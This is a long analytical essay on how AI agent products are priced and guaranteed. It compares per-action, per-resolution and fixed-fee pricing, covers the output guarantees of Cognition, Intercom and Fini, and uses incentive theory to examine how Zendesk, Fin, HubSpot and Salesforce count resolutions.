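Pricing by the action has features of both. In one worked example from Salesforce's price list, an agent books visits for a repair technician in five actions, for $0.50. One of the five actions is a second look at the available time slots, so it is easy to see where to save money.

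If the agent needed only one look, the price would fall to $0.40 and the provider would again have 80-80-100. The second look may be necessary, for instance when the first set of times suits nobody, but the provider earns $0.10 from it whether or not it is. If the provider instead made each action use fewer tokens, the customer's bill would not change and the provider would keep the saving. If the contract allowed it, the provider could also recover the $0.10 lost by skipping the second look by charging 25 credits per action instead of 20, without changing the headline price of a credit.

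Wilkinson reports that half of Agentforce's second-quarter bookings came from customers who had used up their credits and bought more. An agent that did the same work in fewer actions would delay those purchases.

The table compares monthly bills in the $5,000 example. The last three columns are for the leaner agent, which uses 40,000 tokens per task, assuming that a failed attempt uses as many tokens as a successful one.

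| Price | Before the saving | After the saving | Only 7,000 requests arrive | 10,000 arrive, 3,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 per million tokens | $5,000 | $4,000 | $2,800 | $4,000 |
| $0.50 per attempt | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| $0.50 per completed task | $5,000 | $5,000 | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Fixed monthly fee | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Charging a share of the customer's savings would work much like charging per completed task. If each task saved the customer $5 in staff costs and the provider took 10%, the fee would be $0.50, regardless of how many tokens the provider used. The $5 is hard to establish because the customer and the provider have to agree on what the work would have cost without the agent. 董 cites a warning from the payments company Stripe that product changes, marketing campaigns or the season may explain a business result that a software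 supplier wants to charge for. South Cambridgeshire had the same trouble separating the effects of the four-day week from those of the pandemic and lower staff turnover.

### What happened to Fin's costs

Fin has charged by result since 2023, long enough to show how such a price works when costs change. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, said in an interview summarised by TBPN Digest (2025) that each resolution cost the company around $1.20 at launch, while customers paid $0.99. The company therefore lost about 21 cents on each one. Tommy Bettles, who runs financial planning at Fin, confirmed to Chargebee that the product was "margin negative" at first, but gave no figure.

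Much of the improvement came from the agent failing less often. Aisling O'Reilly, Fin's head of pricing, explained that the company's costs depend on how many conversations the agent joins, while its revenue depends on how many it resolves. The cost of a resolution is therefore the cost of a conversation divided by the resolution rate. *Intercom's decisive bet on AI* (Poyar, 2025) puts the early rate at roughly 25%, which with McCabe's figure implies a cost of about $0.30 per conversation. By September 2026, Salesforce reported an average rate of 76%. If a conversation still cost $0.30, a resolution would now cost about $0.39, and Fin would keep 60 cents of each $0.99 even if it used as many tokens per conversation as before.

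These figures are rough. Bettles remembers the early rate as being "in the 30s", the mix of customers has changed, and the cost of a conversation will have changed too. Fin has moved simpler jobs to cheaper models and trained models of its own. McCabe would say only that margins had become "very, very healthy". Still, the price per resolution has stayed at $0.99, so the company has kept any savings on each one.

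Customers could object to paying the same price for something that costs much less to make. But they did not pay for the failures of the early years, and O'Reilly says the company took on all the risk from model costs. A customer that pays per resolution, unlike one that pays per token, has not bought the use of a particular model, so the provider does not overcharge it by switching to a smaller, cheaper one, provided that the answers are as good.

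Workers in the four-day-week trials kept the same pay under the 100-80-100 bargain, but the charge for Fin rose with its output. A business with 1,000 conversations a month would have paid about $248 a month at a resolution rate of 25% and about $752 at 76%.

### A piece rate promises nothing

A charge of $0.50 per task is a piece rate, like paying a garment worker for each shirt she sews. It gives the provider a reason to finish more tasks at lower cost, but it fixes only the price of each task. The 100-80-100 bargain fixes total pay and total output, and both can change under a piece rate.

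The provider's pay rises and falls with demand. In the table, the provider earns $1,500 less in a quiet month with 7,000 requests, even though its agent performs no worse, whereas a salaried employee would still get her full wage. Some providers protect themselves with minimum purchases. Fin requires at least 50 outcomes a month when customers use it with another company's software, and Salesforce's Help Agent comes in prepaid packs of at least 1,000 resolutions, according to Mansfield, who advises companies on negotiating with software suppliers. The smallest pack costs $2,000 at list price. These terms commit the customer to a minimum purchase without requiring the agent to resolve a certain share of requests.

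The provider also makes no promise about output. If 10,000 requests arrive and the agent fails on 3,000, the customer pays $3,500, the same as in the quiet month. But the quiet month left no work over, and now the customer's staff must handle 3,000 requests. At ten minutes each, that takes 500 hours. The $1,500 reduction in the bill covers $3 for each of those hours.

The provider spends $0.24 on computing for each failed task and receives nothing, so it has a reason to avoid failures and may argue that a penalty would add little. But it will try to prevent a failure only while the attempt costs less than the $0.50 it stands to earn. If a hard request needs $0.80 of computing, the provider does better to give up early, even if the customer would gladly have paid $5 to have it settled. An employee under the human bargain can't drop her hardest cases this way and keep her free day.

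A few providers also offer guarantees. The coding-agent company Cognition offers credits if the value of its work falls short, and GTMnow mentions a million-dollar guarantee on Fin's results. Under the ordinary price lists, however, the customer's only remedy for an unresolved request is not paying for it.

### A fixed fee and an output floor

A fixed fee with an output floor comes closer to the human bargain. In the $5,000 example, the provider might promise to complete 95% of the requests that arrive. If it completed only 70%, as in the last column of the table, it would owe a service credit.

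The floor is essential because a fixed fee alone rewards the provider equally for saving tokens and for losing the customer's interest. Under Salesforce's flat price of $125, an employee who stops using the agent costs less to serve than one who uses it all day. Customers can cancel, but usually not until the contract comes up for renewal.

A fixed fee also needs an upper limit on the amount of work. Contracted hours set that limit for an employee, but the parties to an agent contract would have to choose a number. The leaner agent costs $0.24 per task, so the provider would start losing money after about 20,800 tasks. The parties might set the fee to cover up to 10,000 requests and charge $0.50 for each additional one, which would bring back a piece rate only for requests above the limit.

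The two designs divide risk differently between the provider and the customer. With the piece rate, the provider bears the risk of a quiet month and the customer bears much of the risk of a bad agent. With the fixed fee and floor, the customer pays in full for a quiet month, and the provider pays for missing the floor even if the only reason is that requests have become harder. A provider would probably ask for a higher fee or the right to exclude some kinds of request. It also has no reason to do better than the 95% floor, whereas at $0.50 per task it earns more from every extra success.

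### The saving may not survive renewal

Suppose the customer learns that computing now costs the provider $2,400 a month. When the contract ends, the customer offers a price that would return the provider's margin to the original 40%. That price is $4,000 a month, or $0.40 per task (2,400/0.6 = 4,000). The provider has cut its tokens by 20% and its pay has fallen by 20%, as it would have under the price per token, except that it kept the saving until the contract ended.

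When good performance this year raises next year's target or lowers next year's price, the people being measured have a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Soviet factory managers learned to exceed the plan only slightly, because planners treated a large surplus as evidence that the factory could always produce that much. Workers on piece rates have slowed down because they expected the employer to cut the rate once they earned too much.

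The effect can change when a provider makes its agent more efficient, or whether it does so at all. If the engineering work for the 20% saving costs $5,000, the provider recovers that in a little over eight months at $600 a month. It would do the work with a year left on the contract, but with six months left it would do better to wait until the new price was settled. The same applies to an output floor. If a provider completes 99% of requests this year against a floor of 95%, the next contract may raise the floor to 99%.

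Charging a share of savings is especially risky for the provider because the baseline can move. After a year with the agent, the customer's normal cost of service has fallen. If the new contract measures savings from that lower cost, the measured savings are zero and the provider earns nothing, although the agent is doing exactly what it did before.

Human employees face a version of this too. Once staff have shown they can do a week's work in four days, an employer could ask for the fifth day back and expect 125% of the old output. Perpetual Guardian's opt-in form would allow the company to withdraw the day off. Most employers in these trials kept the shorter hours, perhaps because they knew staff would not repeat the effort after losing the reward.

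Competition also pushes prices down, but unlike the ratchet, it gives a provider no reason to hold back improvements. Under the ratchet, a provider's own savings lead to a lower price, so it can protect itself by improving less. When rivals cut their prices, it needs those savings to match them. A price per task keeps token counts off the bill, so many customers will not know how much their provider has saved and will negotiate from other companies' prices instead.

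Those prices have not all moved together. At the 65% resolution rate HubSpot reported in April, 1,000 conversations cost $1,000 under its old price and $325 under its new one. HubSpot presented the change as a way to link price to results and called the new rate among the most competitive in the market. Fin's list price has not changed in over three years. Large customers negotiate their own rates, so the prices they pay may have fallen earlier without a change in list prices.

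Customers can also lose out at renewal. Zendesk applies its new resolution prices to existing customers when they renew, and Mansfield advises large buyers of Help Agent to negotiate protection against price rises at renewal. A provider that wanted to recover the cost of making its agent more efficient would need protection against price cuts, such as a price of $0.50 fixed for two or three years regardless of its token use.

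## Has an AI provider promised a level of output?

OpenAI now charges some customers only for completed tasks, but this kind of pricing doesn't commit a provider to completing any particular number of them. A few providers have offered compensation if their agents do too little. The most ambitious offer comes from Cognition, which sells Devin, an AI agent that writes and repairs software. Cognition's founder, Scott Wu, announced an AI Productivity Guarantee in June in *AI should earn its keep* (2026). If Devin "delivers less engineering value than you're paying for", Cognition will fund the customer's usage, up to $10 million. To qualify, a customer must run Devin's cloud version at "meaningful scale" and meet technical and engagement requirements, according to Cognition's *The AI Productivity Guarantee*.

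### From a finished session to a credit

A session is one run of Devin on a task. When it ends, another AI agent, the estimator, decides whether it produced anything useful. According to Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), a session in which Devin proposed code changes counts only if the customer merged at least one of those proposals, known as pull requests, into its code. Sessions without a pull request, such as a search for security holes or the analysis of a bug, count unless a classifier finds that Devin made no real progress, for instance because it lacked access to a system or the user never answered its question. The classifier removes about 1% to 20% of sessions, depending on the customer.

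The merge rule could remove many more. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, counted 63,599 pull requests by Devin on public GitHub projects between June and August 2026, of which 38,374 (60%) were merged. The rate may differ on companies' private projects, and when a session produces several pull requests, only one has to be merged. Wu's announcement describes a stricter rule, under which a session that "resulted in unmerged PRs" is not useful. A customer would want to know which rule its contract uses. Under either rule, merging is the only step in the measurement that the customer controls, and it means somebody on the customer's side has accepted the work.

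For each session that passes, the estimator calculates the equivalent engineering hours from the user's messages, the code, background on the wider codebase and a full record of Devin's actions. Cognition instructs it to assume the approach a human engineer would have taken, so Devin's own mistakes don't add hours. The estimate also excludes work the user had already done. If the user reports a bug without proposing a fix, the estimate includes the time to find the cause, but if the user supplies a plan, it covers only the time to carry out the plan. The estimate assumes an engineer who already has the right expertise, which lowers it when people use Devin for work outside their own field.

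Cognition then multiplies the hours by a "standard global rate" and compares the result with what the customer has consumed, near the end of the annual contract. Cognition bills large customers in Agent Compute Units, at a price set in each customer's order form. In short,

credit = consumption − (hourly rate × credited hours)

if the answer is positive, with a maximum of $10 million.

Cognition has not published the hourly rate, so this example uses $100. If a customer consumes $1 million of Devin's services and the estimator counts 8,000 hours, those hours are worth $800,000, and Cognition issues credits for the $200,000 shortfall. At $125 an hour there would be no shortfall, and at $80 it would be $360,000.

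Even the $200,000 depends on how you read the promise. On the offer page, Cognition says that credits will cover the gap, while Wu says Cognition will fund usage until the value catches up. If Devin kept producing 80 cents of value per dollar, $200,000 of credits would yield $160,000 of value, leaving the customer $40,000 short. Catching up completely would take $250,000 of usage.

### How closely the estimates match engineers' own

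To test the estimator, Cognition asked Devin's users how long their recent sessions would have taken without it. It collected answers for 258 sessions from 126 users at its enterprise customers, used 25 to develop the estimator's instructions, and tested it on the other 233. The estimates and the users' answers had a correlation of 0.74 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is perfect agreement. About half of the estimates were within a factor of two of the user's figure. Estimates were often two or three times too high or too low, so a four-hour job could be estimated at 90 minutes or ten hours.

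The full estimator is still much better than counting lines of code. Cognition found that it explained 54% of the variation in users' answers on the log scale, while the number of lines changed explained 27% in the 129 sessions that had the necessary data. A two-line repair can take hours of investigation, and much of that work appears only in the session record.

The raw estimates were consistently too low, so Cognition fitted a correction:

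h = 2.28 × m^0.923

where m is the model's estimate in hours and h is the corrected one. One hour becomes 2.28 hours, and ten become about 19. A flat multiplier of 2.08 worked almost equally well. About half of the credited hours therefore come from the correction. Without it, the 8,000 hours in the example would be roughly 3,850, and the shortfall would be about $615,000 instead of $200,000.

The correlation of 0.74 doesn't show that the correction is the right size, because doubling every estimate would leave the correlation unchanged. Cognition also doesn't say which sessions it used to fit the correction. A regression of this kind always has an average error of zero, on the log scale, in the data used to fit it. If Cognition used the 233 test sessions, the finding that the corrected estimates are roughly unbiased would need checking on new sessions.

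Another bias favours the customer. Even after the correction, the users' total was 1.4 times the estimator's. Cognition explains that if a two-hour estimate is equally likely to be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure is one hour or four, which averages 2.5. It chose not to adjust for this. If the same ratio held for the customer in the example, its engineers would put the 8,000 credited hours at 11,200, worth $1.12 million at the assumed rate. Cognition would then pay the customer $200,000 even though the customer's own staff thought it had made a net gain.

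### Do the errors cancel within one customer?

Cognition accepts that single estimates are noisy but argues that the errors are roughly unbiased and independent, so they cancel in a large total. However, it also reports that a little over half of the remaining disagreement (0.58) lies between users rather than between sessions of the same user. This means the estimator is usually too high for some people and too low for others, which casts some doubt on the claim that the errors are independent.

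For k users with n sessions each, the typical error in the average estimate is

s × √(0.58/k + 0.42/(kn))

where s is the typical error for one session on the log scale. If errors follow a bell curve on that scale and half of them are within a factor of two, s is about 1.03. With one user, the typical error stays at a factor of about 2.2 however many sessions she runs. With ten users it falls to around 28%, and with a hundred to around 8%. So a customer with hundreds of users has little to fear from differences between individuals, as long as those differences are unrelated.

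But people at one company share a codebase, coding standards and often a type of work. If the estimator is 20% too generous for the whole company, adding more users won't correct the error. On $1 million of credited value, the error would be about the size of the credit in the example. Cognition gives no breakdown by customer, and its data came from only eight deployments, too few to measure differences between companies well.

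Some of the disagreement comes from how people guess rather than how fast they work. Cognition decided that comparing Devin with an average user was good enough for its purpose. That comparison disadvantages a customer with unusually quick engineers, because Devin is credited with hours those engineers would not have needed, and the customer receives less compensation than it should.

### Other tests of AI time estimates

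METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tried a similar method on its own staff. It had a model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in 5,305 transcripts, which seven people generated in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) includes a harder test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated the length of 1,000 software tasks using only the title and description of each request.

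| Study | Tasks checked | Compared with | Correlation (log scale) | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 233 | Users' estimates | 0.74 | Too low before correction |
| METR | 34 | Staff estimates | 0.83 | Too high |
| Anthropic | 1,000 | Tracked working time | 0.46 | Short tasks too high, long tasks too low |

The correlations can't be used to rank the three systems, because the tasks, the information supplied and the standard of comparison all differ. The direction of the errors is more informative: METR's model usually gave higher time estimates than its staff did, while Cognition's uncorrected model gave lower ones. METR suggests that its model's estimates were high partly because the model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and missed cases where a new session was a second attempt at a failed one. Another reason it suggests is that its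 staff specialise, so they work faster on their own tasks than a generic experienced engineer would. Cognition's merge rule should remove many of the failed attempts, but not the effect of specialisation.

A correction therefore applies only to one version of one estimator. When Epoch AI, a research group, applied METR's approach to work on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, it used code changes instead of full transcripts and warned that METR's validation did not apply. Wu says Cognition will keep revising its method, so a customer's shortfall could be calculated with a different estimator from the one in use when the customer signed up.

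Anthropic's study is the only one of the three that used recorded working time. In it, developers' estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the time the tasks actually took. Cognition treats users' estimates as the truth, so an estimator that matched them perfectly would still repeat their errors. Devin's users could see the finished work, so they may have been more accurate than developers who estimated in advance, but nobody timed the same tasks without Devin. Users who gave video interviews also knew they were talking to Cognition, and those who volunteered may have been keener on Devin than their colleagues.

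### What is a credited hour worth?

A single global rate suits some customers better than others. Suppose the rate is $100 an hour but a customer's own engineers cost $50 an hour. If the customer uses $1 million of the service and gets 10,000 credited hours, it has no claim, even though its engineers could have done the work for $500,000. The newsletter Memorandum objects in *Devin Bills By The Hour* (2026) that customers are paying "at a rate only one party has ever seen". Participating customers may well learn the rate privately, but outsiders can't judge how generous the guarantee is without knowing it.

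Anthropic does roughly the opposite with Claude Code. *Claude Code usage analytics* describes a dashboard that estimates the product's annual value, shows every formula, and lets customers replace the assumptions with their own figures, including their real labour costs. The page offers no compensation if the resulting estimate is disappointing.

The larger difficulty is that people use AI agents for work they would not otherwise have done. METR looked at eight of one employee's pull requests and counted 3.5 of them as work that person would have skipped without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time. METR also cites an internal Anthropic survey in which the share of such work was 27%. If 27% of 10,000 credited hours went on extra work, Devin replaced $730,000 of engineering at the assumed $100 an hour, not $1 million. The extra work had some value, but presumably less than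 $100 an hour, since nobody had been willing to pay an engineer to do it.

In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found a similar gap between speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work increased only 1.4 to 2 times. These figures are also self-reported, and METR gives reasons to doubt their size.

Cognition concedes much of this. It says that engineering hours are not the same as business value, since an hour spent on a critical fault counts the same as one spent on a project that is later cancelled. The estimator also ignores defects that appear after a merge, which can take more time to fix than Devin saved. In the talk *How Forward Deployed Engineering is done at Cognition*, Jia Wu (2026), one of the company's engineering leads, calls return on investment an ambiguous and unsolved question, and raises the objection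 that an estimate of hours may just be another measure of activity. Cognition's other evidence includes delivery times and the number of pull requests, but neither is part of the guarantee.

### Value for money instead of steady output

Cognition promises only that the credited value will at least equal the bill, which can shrink, whereas the 100-80-100 bargain holds output steady. Suppose a customer spent $1 million last year and got 12,000 credited hours, then spends $800,000 this year and gets 8,000. At the assumed $100 an hour, the value equals the bill, so Cognition owes nothing even though output has fallen by a third. Under a 100-80-100 contract, the customer would still pay $1 million and Cognition would still owe 12,000 hours.

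A customer that gets exactly $1 of credited value for each dollar it spends has probably lost money overall. Its engineers spend time instructing Devin and reviewing the results, and Cognition's published method does not subtract review time.

The guarantee does improve Cognition's incentives in one respect. Cognition charges for usage, so it normally earns more when usage is wasted. But once a customer is in shortfall, each additional dollar of unproductive usage also adds a dollar to the credits Cognition owes, until the credits reach the cap. Above the break-even point, Cognition again earns more from wasted usage.

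Cognition also runs the measurement. Customers can retrieve some of the inputs themselves. Cognition's documentation page *Get Session Metrics* lists the number of sessions, the number with merged pull requests and the average compute units per session, but not the hours. By contrast, university researchers analysed South Cambridgeshire's trial.

If the customer has a claim, it is compensated in credits for the same product that fell short. Credits cost Cognition less than cash would. If computing makes up 60% of the price, as in the earlier $5,000 example, $200,000 of credits cost Cognition $120,000, and nothing if the customer leaves without using them. The customer also has to wait until near the end of the year for the comparison, while an employer in the human trials could withdraw the free day much sooner.

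### Guarantees in customer service

Cognition's method would be hard to copy in most other office work. Turaga (2026) points out in *On measuring productivity gains through AI* that coding agents keep full transcripts that companies can link to the resulting code, while sales, finance and legal departments seldom have comparable records. Customer service is an exception because companies that sell AI for it already count resolutions, and two of them offer to pay if the count is too low.

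Intercom's *The Fin Million Dollar Guarantee* offers $1 million to large customers of its agent Fin if the resolution rate does not reach 65%. To qualify, customers must have more than 250,000 conversations a month, be in North America or Europe, and use Intercom's or Zendesk's helpdesk software. Intercom's *What is the Fin Guarantee?* gives 65% as the rate that human agents achieved in the company's studies. According to Faughnan's help article on the guarantee, the rate covers live chat and email conversations resolved without human involvement.

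This is a guaranteed minimum rate of output, and the payment is substantial. At the list price of $0.99 per resolution, a customer with 250,000 conversations a month and a 65% resolution rate would pay about $161,000 a month, so $1 million is roughly six months' fees.

But the floor is well below Fin's average rate of 76%. If a customer's rate fell from 76% to 66%, another 25,000 conversations a month would reach its staff and Intercom would owe nothing. Intercom would owe nothing even if the customer's own employees used to resolve 80%, because the baseline is human agents in general. The payment is a flat sum, so a rate of 64% costs Intercom as much as a rate of 30%. Once Fin clearly can't reach the floor, the guarantee gives Intercom no further reason to improve the rate, though the $0.99 it earns for each resolution still does.

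Intercom separately offers new customers a refund of up to $1 million in fees if they are not fully satisfied in the first 90 days. The legal terms, in *Fin Guarantee* (2025), require at least 250 paid conversations and let the customer choose cash or credit. The two sides don't have to agree on a measure of output, and the customer, like the employer at Perpetual Guardian, doesn't have to prove anything. Dissatisfaction is enough, although Intercom may refuse a request made in bad faith. But the right to a refund lasts only three months, and Intercom can cancel the offer at any time.

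Fini, a smaller rival, promises more. Its co-founder, Singla, writes in *The Fini 90-Day Money-Back Guarantee* that companies with over a million support tickets a year pay nothing unless Fini meets three targets within 90 days. It must resolve 80% of eligible tickets, send first replies in under 30 seconds, and get higher satisfaction scores than the customer's own human agents. Of all the targets in these guarantees, the last is closest to the baseline in the human bargain, because it compares Fini with the customer's own staff. It also extends the guarantee to quality as well as quantity.

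But the same page gives the resolution target as 90% in one place and 80% in another, and how much it promises depends heavily on which tickets count as "eligible". Fini measures the results in its own dashboard. One customer it cites as proof has just over 70% of its tickets resolved end to end, which would miss both targets if the figures use the same definitions.

Customers may also have negotiated minimum output levels in unpublished contracts. The law firm Faegre Drinker recommended in March 2026 that contracts for AI agents include measurable standards for throughput, quality and timeliness, much as outsourcing contracts do.

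No customer had publicly reported a payout or a dispute under any of these guarantees by early December 2026. It is too early to conclude much from this about Cognition's guarantee, because a customer that signed a one-year contract when it opened in June won't reach the comparison until about spring 2027.

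## Where does counted output differ from what the customer wanted?

The guarantees from Intercom and Fini pay out based on a resolution rate, and many outcome-based prices also depend on counting resolutions. Both are only as reliable as the rule for what counts as a resolution. Long before anyone sold AI agents, economists used the examples of teachers, builders and factory workers to work out what goes wrong when pay depends on an imperfect count.

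### Paying for one of two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect creative thinking and good writing in favor of the narrow skills tested, and preferred a fixed wage. The model largely supports the opponents. Paying for one part of a job draws attention away from the others, so the harder those others are to measure, the less pay should depend on the measured part.

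An AI agent doesn't respond to its provider's revenue, but the provider's engineers choose what to tune it for. Suppose they can put effort into getting conversations closed (e₁) and into getting users' problems solved (e₂), where a user is the person who writes in for help. The value to the customer and the count on which it pays are

value = v₁e₁ + v₂e₂

count = m₁e₁ + m₂e₂

The customer pays a fixed sum plus s for each unit of the count. If effort costs the provider (e₁² + e₂²)/2, so that each extra unit costs more than the last, the provider does best with

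e₁ = s·m₁ and e₂ = s·m₂

The customer's values, v₁ and v₂, do not appear in the provider's choice. They matter only through the rate, which is best for the two parties together at

s = (v₁m₁ + v₂m₂)/(m₁² + m₂²)

Suppose a unit of closing effort is worth $1,000 to the customer and raises the count by two, while a unit of solving effort is worth $2,000 and raises the count by one. The best rate is then $800 per unit of the count.

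| Arrangement | Closing effort | Solving effort | Value | Cost of effort | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal for both together | 1.0 | 2.0 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Best rate on this count | 1.6 | 0.8 | $3,200 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Best rate on a count that ignores solving | 1.0 | 0.0 | $1,000 | $500 | $500 |

At the best possible rate, the provider still puts twice as much effort into closing as into solving, when the customer needs the reverse. A higher rate does not correct this ratio. Doubling the rate to $1,600 would double both kinds of effort and raise their cost to $6,400, equal to all the value they produce.

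This example involves no luck or measurement error. Older theories explained weak incentives by the risk that stronger ones would impose on a worker. That would suggest paying a large software company entirely by results, since one customer's bad month hardly matters to it. But *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that paying for something other than the principal's real objective generally gives imperfect incentives even to a party that doesn't mind risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) treats distortion and risk as two separate properties of a performance measure. The distinction is useful here because an agent that handles 10,000 requests a month gives the customer plenty of data to average out random error, but averaging doesn't remove distortion.

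In Holmstrom and Milgrom's home renovation example, a homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without those qualities, and the builder must divide attention between them and the deadline, the best contract in the model pays a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality. The human four-day-week trials mostly resembled this contract, with a fixed salary and a loose idea of output.

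The result depends on the builder doing a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. That is a fair assumption about people, many of whom like doing a job properly. It is less safe for the provider of an AI agent, who pays for every token and so saves money on a fixed-fee contract by doing less. Under the same theory, piece rates can work when somebody can check quality, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories with piece rates often monitor quality carefully. Outcome-based pricing therefore needs a good test of whether each result is real.

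### What four companies bill as a resolution

Ederer, Holden and Meyer write that one way to game an incentive scheme is to use classification rules to improve "apparent, though not actual, performance". In customer service, the provider usually writes the classification rule. Zendesk, Fin, HubSpot and Salesforce all bill for resolutions, but the same conversation can count as a resolution under one company's terms and not under another's.

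| Provider | User goes silent after an answer | A person takes over | User comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zendesk, tiers introduced in May 2026 | Charge after 72 hours, if a language model judges the request resolved | No charge | Follow-up within 72 hours prevents the charge |
| Fin | Charge | No charge if the user asks or a general escalation rule applies; $0.99 for a handover that the customer built into a procedure | Return to the same conversation cancels the charge, even in a later billing period |
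| HubSpot | Charge after 72 hours, if the agent shared a source or performed an action | No charge if the user asks within 72 hours; a member of staff stepping in does not prevent it | After 72 hours, another resolution means another charge |
| Salesforce Help Agent | Charge after two hours by message or ten minutes by voice, if there were at least two turns | No charge, unless the user's final feedback is explicitly positive | Only the original session matters |

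All four treat a customer's silence as possible evidence of success. Suppose a man asks an online shop's AI agent where his refund is. The agent asks for his order number, he gives it, and the agent replies with a link to the refund policy, which he has already read. He closes the window and phones the shop the next morning.

Suppose a customer gets an answer from a shop's AI agent but still phones the shop for help. Fin charges the shop $0.99 because the customer got an answer and didn't ask the agent for more help. HubSpot charges $0.50 once 72 hours have passed, and Salesforce charges $2 after two hours. Zendesk charges only if its model classifies the transcript as showing that the customer got what he needed. The shop also pays someone to answer his call.

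Suppose a woman asks the same question, follows the link, and finds that her refund isn't due until Friday. She closes the window too. Her transcript is identical to his, so no one could tell from the transcripts which of them the agent had helped. The Pricing Conundrum raises this objection to relying on silence and automated checks in general, with the example of a shopper who gives up and buys furniture elsewhere.

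According to Sher, Fin's billing rules count a frustrated user who leaves after an answer as an "assumed resolution", and the customer pays. If Fin detects the frustration and passes the user to a person, there is no charge. The customer also pays nothing if the user disappears after Fin asks a clarifying question, but pays $0.99 if the user disappears after Fin gives an answer. An agent that guesses could therefore earn money where a more careful one would not. Nothing suggests that Intercom tunes Fin to guess, but engineers could end up with an agent that guesses without intending to, if they kept whichever version had the higher resolution rate.

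One of Fin's rules is hard to defend. Customers can set Fin to collect some details before passing a user to a person. If a user asks for a person but stops replying without giving those details, Fin still records a resolution and charges the customer for it. Yet elsewhere on the same page, Sher promises no charge if a user explicitly asks for a human "at any point".

According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a conversation's status becomes final 72 hours after the user's last message, and later complaints or requests for a transfer do not change it. Only a handover that the user initiates prevents the conversation from counting as resolved. Read literally, this means the customer may still pay when the agent shares an article and then hands over the conversation because its confidence is low. A user who returns to an email thread on the fourth day because the first answer was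 wrong can trigger a second charge.

When Salesforce announced Help Agent, it promised not to charge if someone "walks away unhappy". But in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Prasad Raje, who leads product development for Salesforce's service agents, told Martin that the charge is waived only if the user gives negative feedback or asks for a person before leaving. Asked about someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor, Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next". That is true, but Salesforce still counts the departure as a success and charges $2 for it.

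Zendesk's current rule is the strictest of the four. It sorts each conversation into one of three tiers. A "verified resolution" has passed the language model's check. In a "contained resolution", the user went away but the check could not confirm success. An "assisted escalation" ended with a person. The last two tiers do not use up the customer's allowance. Customers can see each conversation's tier and the reason for it, although Zendesk is moving existing accounts to the new system in phases.

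Zendesk's earlier rules already required an AI check for chatbot conversations, but they were looser for automatic email replies. Zendesk counted a resolution if a user clicked on a suggested article and neither the user nor the staff wrote again for 72 hours, although opening an article is poor evidence that it helped.

Atlassian, which makes software for managing projects and support requests, also leaves the final decision to a language model. *About customer service agent resolutions* requires the agent to give a complete answer, avoid handing the conversation to a person or creating a work item, and satisfy the system's own "judge". A model reading the transcript should catch answers that are clearly off topic. But Atlassian both sends the bill and runs the judge, and a small change to the judge's instructions could alter thousands of charges.

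The effect on a customer could be large. At Fin's average resolution rate of 76%, 1,000 conversations lead to 760 charges, totaling about $752. If a fifth of those 760 users had given up, the agent would have solved 608 problems at about $1.24 each. The true resolution rate would be 61%, below the 65% in Intercom's million-dollar guarantee, but Intercom would owe nothing because the recorded rate would still be 76%.

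### Useful work before a handover

The rules can also make the count too low. Craig Durr, an analyst who advises companies on this kind of software, describes an agent that checks a user's identity, finds the order, and passes the case to an employee, who finishes it in two minutes instead of 15. The customer isn't charged for the agent's work, according to TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*. If the employee costs $30 an hour, the 13 minutes saved are worth $6.50 to the customer, more than three times what Salesforce charges for a complete resolution.

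Raje of Salesforce told Martin that Help Agent may perform many valuable activities before an escalation and Salesforce may still earn nothing, because the customer then has to pay for a person. What Salesforce earns depends on the tariff the customer chose. In Salesforce's *Flex Credits Rate Card* (2026), a resolution costs the same as 20 ordinary actions. If an agent performs six actions and then hands over to a person, Salesforce earns $0.60 if the customer pays per action and nothing if the customer pays per resolution.

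This is a good deal for the customer on that one conversation, but a provider paid only for complete resolutions has no direct reason to improve its handovers. It gains nothing from a clear summary for the next person, and it benefits if the agent holds on to a conversation a little longer in case the user gives up. An agent that hands over well could save staff a lot of time and still have a mediocre resolution rate.

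Intercom has partly solved this by charging for some of Fin's handovers. A customer can set up a procedure, which is a fixed series of steps such as checking an account and collecting documents, and have it end by passing the user to a person. Intercom charges $0.99 each time Fin completes one. My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* (2026) dates the change to late 2025, when Intercom began selling "outcomes" instead of "resolutions", and complains that Intercom billed for more things at the same price per unit. My AskAI sells a competing agent, but it says Intercom was open about the change.

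The customer pays for some of Fin's handovers to staff but not others. If the customer writes into a procedure that Fin should pass large refund requests to a person, each successful handover costs $0.99. The handover is free if the customer writes the same instruction as a general escalation rule, although the user and the employee may see no difference. Fin's "outcomes per month" therefore include both finished requests and requests that staff still had to finish, which would make the figure a misleading baseline for setting a minimum output.

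Zendesk records assisted escalations as a separate tier and doesn't charge for them. This gives the customer a better picture of the agent's work, but Zendesk still has the weak incentive. Zendesk says it introduced the tiers because its old reports left out partly automated work.

### Why providers count silence

Providers have reasonable arguments for these rules. Most people who get what they need from a customer-service chat don't stay to confirm it. If an agent helps 700 of 1,000 users but only 30% of them say so, a provider that billed only for confirmed successes could charge for 210. To earn the $693 it would get by billing all 700 at $0.99, it would have to charge $3.30 per confirmed success. The customer's total bill would be the same, but it would depend on how many of the users who were helped said so.

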